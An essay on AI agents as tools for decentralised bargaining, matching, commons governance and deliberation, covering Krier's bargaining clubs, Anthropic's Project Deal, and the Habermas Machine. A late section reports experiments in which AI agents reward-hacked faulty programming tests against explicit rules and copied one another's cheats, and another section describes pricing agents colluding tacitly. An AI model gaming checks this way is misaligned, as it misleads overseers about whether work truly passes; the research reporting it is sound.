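| She has a right to quiet | Quiet, and nobody pays | Quiet, and nobody pays |

When bargaining is easy, the band stops playing in the garage whoever starts with the right, but she is £40 richer if the right is hers. If she slept just as badly but could pay the band only £20, it would keep playing even though bargaining was easy. The starting rights therefore affect people's welfare however good their agents are.

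Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to make many such deals possible. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once, or start negotiating for a holiday home 18 months in advance, because it costs very little to run. But it has to know what its user wants. This is fairly easy when the user is selling a house and mostly cares about price and speed, and much harder when the user is buying one and cares about schools, light, noise and the journey to work.

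Agents could also make better matching systems practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match applicants with jobs so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires everyone to rank a long list of options, which few people have the patience to do. An agent could work out a person's ranking from a conversation. A single program would then match everyone, much as a planner would, but applicants could still turn down the job.

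### When a deal needs many signatures

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines personal AI agents settling conflicts that affect many people, such as noise, across whole cities. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel lorries use the street. A lorry's agent either pays or finds another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their prices at once. When a factory wants to emit more fumes, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition within moments and name a joint price.

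A deal that needs everyone's consent lets each person hold out for more money. Krier proposes a bargaining club to address this. Each resident privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and the software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. He argues that exaggerating would then be pointless, because it could make the deal fail and would not raise the exaggerator's payment.

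This is only partly right. Suppose somebody wants to hold a late party on a street with ten other households. Nine would accept £2 each, and the tenth, which has a newborn baby, would accept £5, so the party does £23 worth of harm. If every household must agree and all are paid the same, the club has to ask for £50. A host who would pay at most £40 cancels, although the party was worth more to him than the harm it would do. If the host would pay £60, the household with the baby can also gain by claiming to need £6, which raises every household's payment. The club could pay each household its own stated minimum instead, but then all ten would have a reason to exaggerate.

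Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would make absurd claims expensive. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge the parents of a sick child for having a good reason to object. Agents make haggling easier, but people still have motives to lie.

### Costs that fall on people outside the deal

The residents in these examples all have agents, but a factory's fumes may also harm children, visitors and people not yet born, none of whom is represented in the bargaining. If a coalition of today's residents accepts £2 million for fumes that will do £5 million of damage, mostly after they have moved away, every party to the bargain can be satisfied.

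The agents themselves can cause problems that nobody bargains over. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. If 1,000 people each apply to 10 of 500 employers, the average employer reads 20 applications. If agents make it effortless to apply to 200, the average employer gets 400, but there are no more jobs than before. A tailored letter also stops being a sign that the applicant really wants the job. Each applicant still has reason to use the agent, because everyone else does.

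A small fee for each job application would reduce the number sent. The internet company Cloudflare already applies the same principle by letting website owners charge AI programs for reading their pages. But somebody has to set up the charge, and a fee that a well-paid engineer would hardly notice may deter an unemployed cleaner.

### Unequal agents

In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade goods on behalf of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) explains that Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then haggled without consulting the employees again, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

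Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

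People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, so users could not make up for a weak model that way. The traders were volunteers from one company playing for small sums. In a market for flats or wages, the same proportional gap would matter far more, and people who don't notice a disadvantage are unlikely to switch to a better agent.

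Getting a slightly worse price still leaves both sides better off than having no deal, but the weakest agents can accept deals that are worse than none. In experiments on supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that up to 22.4 per cent of deals agreed by the least capable group of models lost money for one of the parties. None of the deals agreed by the most capable models did. As cheap models improve, they will probably stop accepting loss-making deals, but they may still get worse prices than better negotiators.

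*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies. One is to give everybody a decent basic agent, which Krier compares to providing a public defender. The other is to let agents deal only with agents of similar ability, but this might leave a tenant with a cheap agent unable to rent from any landlord who uses an expensive one. The paper also points out that agents could reduce some inequalities, since online platforms already have great power over users who face them alone.

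### Agents that collude

Lower bargaining costs also help sellers make deals with each other at their customers' expense, and sellers may be able to keep prices high without talking at all. Take two cafés that sell the same lunch, which costs £6 to make. At £10 they share 100 customers and each earns £200 a day. If one cuts its price to £9, it gets all the customers and earns £300 a day until the other matches the price, after which each earns £150. If the rival takes a week to react, the first café earns an extra £700 before its losses begin. If the rival uses an AI agent that reacts within a minute, the first café gains almost nothing. When both cafés can react that fast, each has reason to stay at £10, and customers pay the higher price without the cafés having made an agreement.

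Shahidi and colleagues mention in passing that AI agents might set prices, with complications similar to those economists have studied in simpler pricing algorithms. Competition authorities will find this hard to police, because a coalition of residents naming a joint price to a factory acts much like a cartel. The two differ in who pays and how much power the payer had to begin with, so a program that looks only for coordination would flag both.

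### Rules made by the people who use them

Shared resources such as fishing grounds are hard to manage through a series of separate bargains. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin illustrated the difficulty with a pasture that anyone could use. If one more cow earns its owner £100 but costs each of ten herders £15 in lost grass, the owner gains £85 and the herders as a group lose £50. Each herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Many people concluded that only private ownership or a government could prevent this.

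The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that they had overlooked another possibility. Hardin's pasture had no rules, but real communities often make their own. She documented fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had looked after them, some for centuries.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists eight principles that long-lived arrangements for managing a shared resource tend to follow. On an irrigation canal run this way, for example, everyone would know which farms may take water, and a farm that takes more would also do more of the digging. The farmers can change the rules, and they watch the sluices themselves or appoint someone who answers to them. A first offence brings a small fine, and a cheap local hearing settles disputes. The government accepts the farmers' right to run the canal. If several canals share a river, each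 keeps its own council and a joint body divides the water.

The last feature is an example of polycentric governance, or rule by several partly independent bodies with overlapping authority. It lets the users of one canal try a new rule without risking the whole river. Ostrom drew the principles from arrangements that had lasted, and arrangements that failed tended not to follow them. This makes the principles a good guide, but it does not prove that a community that adopts them will succeed.

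Garrido-Merchán proposes applying them to AI. Communities could jointly govern data, computing power, models, the tests used to evaluate models, and energy. Some already do part of this. Members of data cooperatives control how others use their pooled records, and the BigScience project trained an openly licensed language model on publicly funded supercomputers. Hospitals could use federated learning to train a model together without handing over their patients' records.

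The analogy with pastures fits computing power better than it fits models. A chip that is busy with one person's task cannot do another's, but copying a model does not use it up. The danger with models is that everyone uses them and nobody pays for their upkeep. Garrido-Merchán also warns of "openwashing", in which a company calls its model open but keeps control of it, and of the shortage of computing power. Even a cooperative with excellent rules depends on whoever rents it the chips. The paper classifies institutions and does not measure whether people are better off under them.

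Formally decentralised rules can also hide control by a few people. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online groups whose members vote on proposals with digital tokens, and software carries out the decisions. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, describe how a few holders own many of the tokens and how few members vote. If holders of 10 per cent of the tokens take part, someone with 6 per cent can decide the vote. Anyone with enough money can buy control of a DAO, whereas farmers on Ostrom's canal have a say because the rules affect them.

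### Finding a statement that a group accepts

Some questions, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, have no sensible price. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an AI mediator for such questions on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would come to agree if they reasoned together under ideal conditions.

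Participants worked in groups of about five. Each privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons for it. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The program counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading statements. Members then ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The program produced revised statements, and the members ranked these too. Each question took about 15 minutes.

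The counting rule favours statements that many people find acceptable. Suppose two members want a voting age of 16, two want 18, and one wants 16 for local elections only. If the local option is everyone else's second choice, it beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one person ranked it first.

In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine wrote longer statements, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. Groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers repeated the main results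 in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

The machine beat a briefly trained participant by 12 points, which is a modest success, and professional mediators might have done better. The human mediators also had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summed up the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. After the criticism round, the machine gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system.

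That essay also raises the problem that the second model may predict some people's rankings less accurately, for instance if they write in non-standard English. The real votes limit the damage, but members can vote only on the statements the machine selects. A dishonest operator could exploit this selection. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI explained how opinions moved, but a government could train its own mediator to leave out statements it disliked.

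A post from Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. People who argue in a village hall may learn to trust each other, and they will need that trust in the next dispute. Participants in the experiment wrote to a machine and had nothing at stake. Agreeing on a paragraph about taxes would be much harder if it determined who had to pay them.

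### Central standards and local decisions

Few people who favour decentralised coordination want to do without a state. In Krier's design, the state enforces contracts and basic rights, and it forbids acts whose harm no payment could compensate for, such as making a pandemic pathogen. Companies offer AI agents within the law, and users adjust them within the company's terms. Elected bodies decide who starts with which rights. Krier would also let communities settle some questions by equal votes, so that the rich cannot buy the power to decide a neighbourhood's character.

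In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a federal arrangement that treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside the people, the state and companies. Each of the four could check the others at several levels of government. The three writers classify AI systems this way because the systems already shape important decisions, not because they consider them persons. A company might use this framing to blame its AI for a bad decision, so the law would still have to specify which people are responsible. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy that is willing to divide power.

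The centre could also insure local bodies against disaster. In the earlier example of a hundred farming districts that choose their own policies, about five districts fail each year, and each of those is 50 tonnes of grain short. The centre could cover the shortage by collecting about 2.6 tonnes from each of the other 95. It would need to know which harvests had failed, but not how anybody should farm. Districts might take less care if they were fully insured, so the insurance could cover 45 of the missing 50 tonnes and leave the district to find the rest.

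However, an insurer can abuse its position. A government that holds the grain reserve can withhold grain from districts that vote against the ruling party. Krier acknowledges a version of this problem, that nobody can force a sovereign ruler to keep a promise, and hopes that public records of every bargain would discourage cheating. Such records help where voters can act on them. Elsewhere, districts would be safer if several bodies held the reserves and released grain by a fixed rule.

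People also need ways to appeal and to leave. Someone whose council refuses her a flat could appeal to a tribunal that the council neither appoints nor pays. Leaving is difficult. An agent that has spent ten years learning a person's tastes is hard to replace unless she can take its record of them with her, although Krier expects people to switch agents with almost no difficulty. Moving to another city means finding a new home and perhaps a new job.

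### Who should hold power over AI

These designs depend on who controls the AI. In his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that nobody should control all of it. Barak works on AI safety at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. He was responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had tentatively suggested that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Barak thinks this resembles a benevolent dictatorship, with the AI as a parent.

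His own rule is that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", whether that party is a government, a careful company or a well-meaning AI. He says training good values into a model is worthwhile but can't replace democracy. He credits America's survival to its checks and balances, since not all of its presidents have been saints or geniuses.

Barak concedes that the technology tends towards centralisation. Computers shrank from IBM's mainframes to machines that people could keep at home, whereas AI systems need ever larger data centres. He thinks people and legislators can still choose to spread the power, but he does not explain how.

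He also responds to the argument that safety requires central control. He notes that there really were Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy era, and that in hindsight the loss of freedom was still not worth it. The example is a useful warning about exaggerated threats, but it does not settle whether a weapon that any individual could make would justify central control, because no spy of the 1950s could have killed millions of people alone.

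### Depending on a few suppliers

Millions of people could each have a personal agent and still depend on a handful of companies. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop's own agent is convenient and has information about the stock, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. The shop can also block outside agents. Even the agents users bring usually run on a large company's model, and agents built on the same model may share its mistakes. The high cost of training a leading model also limits how many developers can compete, which weakens Goldfarb's case that AI will spread widely.

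People whose writing and data are used to train AI models could counterbalance the power of AI companies. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that information producers such as journalists, researchers and artists negotiate jointly with these companies over payment and permitted uses. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. A newspaper that withholds its articles alone barely affects a model, but it might have a larger effect if a thousand newspapers did the same.

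They want governments to make clear that competition law allows this. One risk of the plan is that the coalition could win a price so high that only the largest AI companies could pay it. The plan might work better if the coalition charged small developers less.

### Bad habits that spread

Local bodies can recover from mistakes by copying neighbours who did better, but they can also copy neighbours who cheat. Vaid (2026) tested this on AI agents in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, as care-home staff might reduce falls by keeping residents in their chairs.

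Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose in every round. Among the others, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid also planted honest agents. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds where these agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

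The later cheats were not randomly assigned, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent could partly reflect other differences between parts of a network. Smaller experiments that controlled what each agent saw support the same conclusion. When agents running GPT-4.1, an older model, were shown one cheat that the system had accepted, cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent. Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated.

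The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment without a network, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation (70 per cent compared with 32 per cent). The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

Behaviour also varied widely between models. The networks all used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. All the tasks were programming problems on which honest work was bound to fail, so the percentages do not apply to agents that bargain about rent or noise. Still, agents that read one another's past deals could learn a trick for deceiving tenants in the same way.

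The results also matter for mixed designs, in which a centre sets standards for thousands of local bodies. The cheating began with a bad standard, a faulty test that applied to every agent, so such a centre needs to hear quickly when a standard is wrong. Vaid found that warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When a cheat was labelled as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat carried no label.

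### From small groups to cities and countries

All these experiments are much smaller than a city. *Project Deal* had 69 traders, the Habermas Machine worked with groups of about five, and the largest of Vaid's networks contained 256 programs and no people. The country-level evidence in these studies comes from older methods. Tessler and colleagues note that France, Canada and Iceland have used large citizens' assemblies for important national decisions, and that research on such assemblies has found both better and worse decisions.

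*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and other people affected by the United States' national rules for allocating donated kidneys helped to rewrite them. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, which took 20 years to reach. AI might have shortened the work of reading comments and drafting compromises, but people also had to gather evidence and accept that some patients would wait longer.

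Online tools such as Pol.is already let large numbers of people vote on short statements and show where opinions cluster, but they handle the reasons behind those opinions less well. The Habermas Machine could in principle read far more opinions than a human mediator, but a city of 100,000 could not hold one conversation the way five people can. If residents met in groups of five and the machine merged five statements at a time, it would take eight stages to reach a single text. If each stage lost a tenth of what mattered to people, as each layer of managers did in the earlier example, 43 per cent would remain.

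Markets coordinate whole countries without AI, so AI agents should be judged by what they would add. Shahidi and colleagues say that the net effect on welfare is still an empirical question. A city could start to measure it by offering residents agents to handle disputes about noise and parking in half of its streets, chosen at random. It would need to ask every household about sleep, money and trust, including households without an agent and those in neighbouring streets, where lorries might have been diverted.
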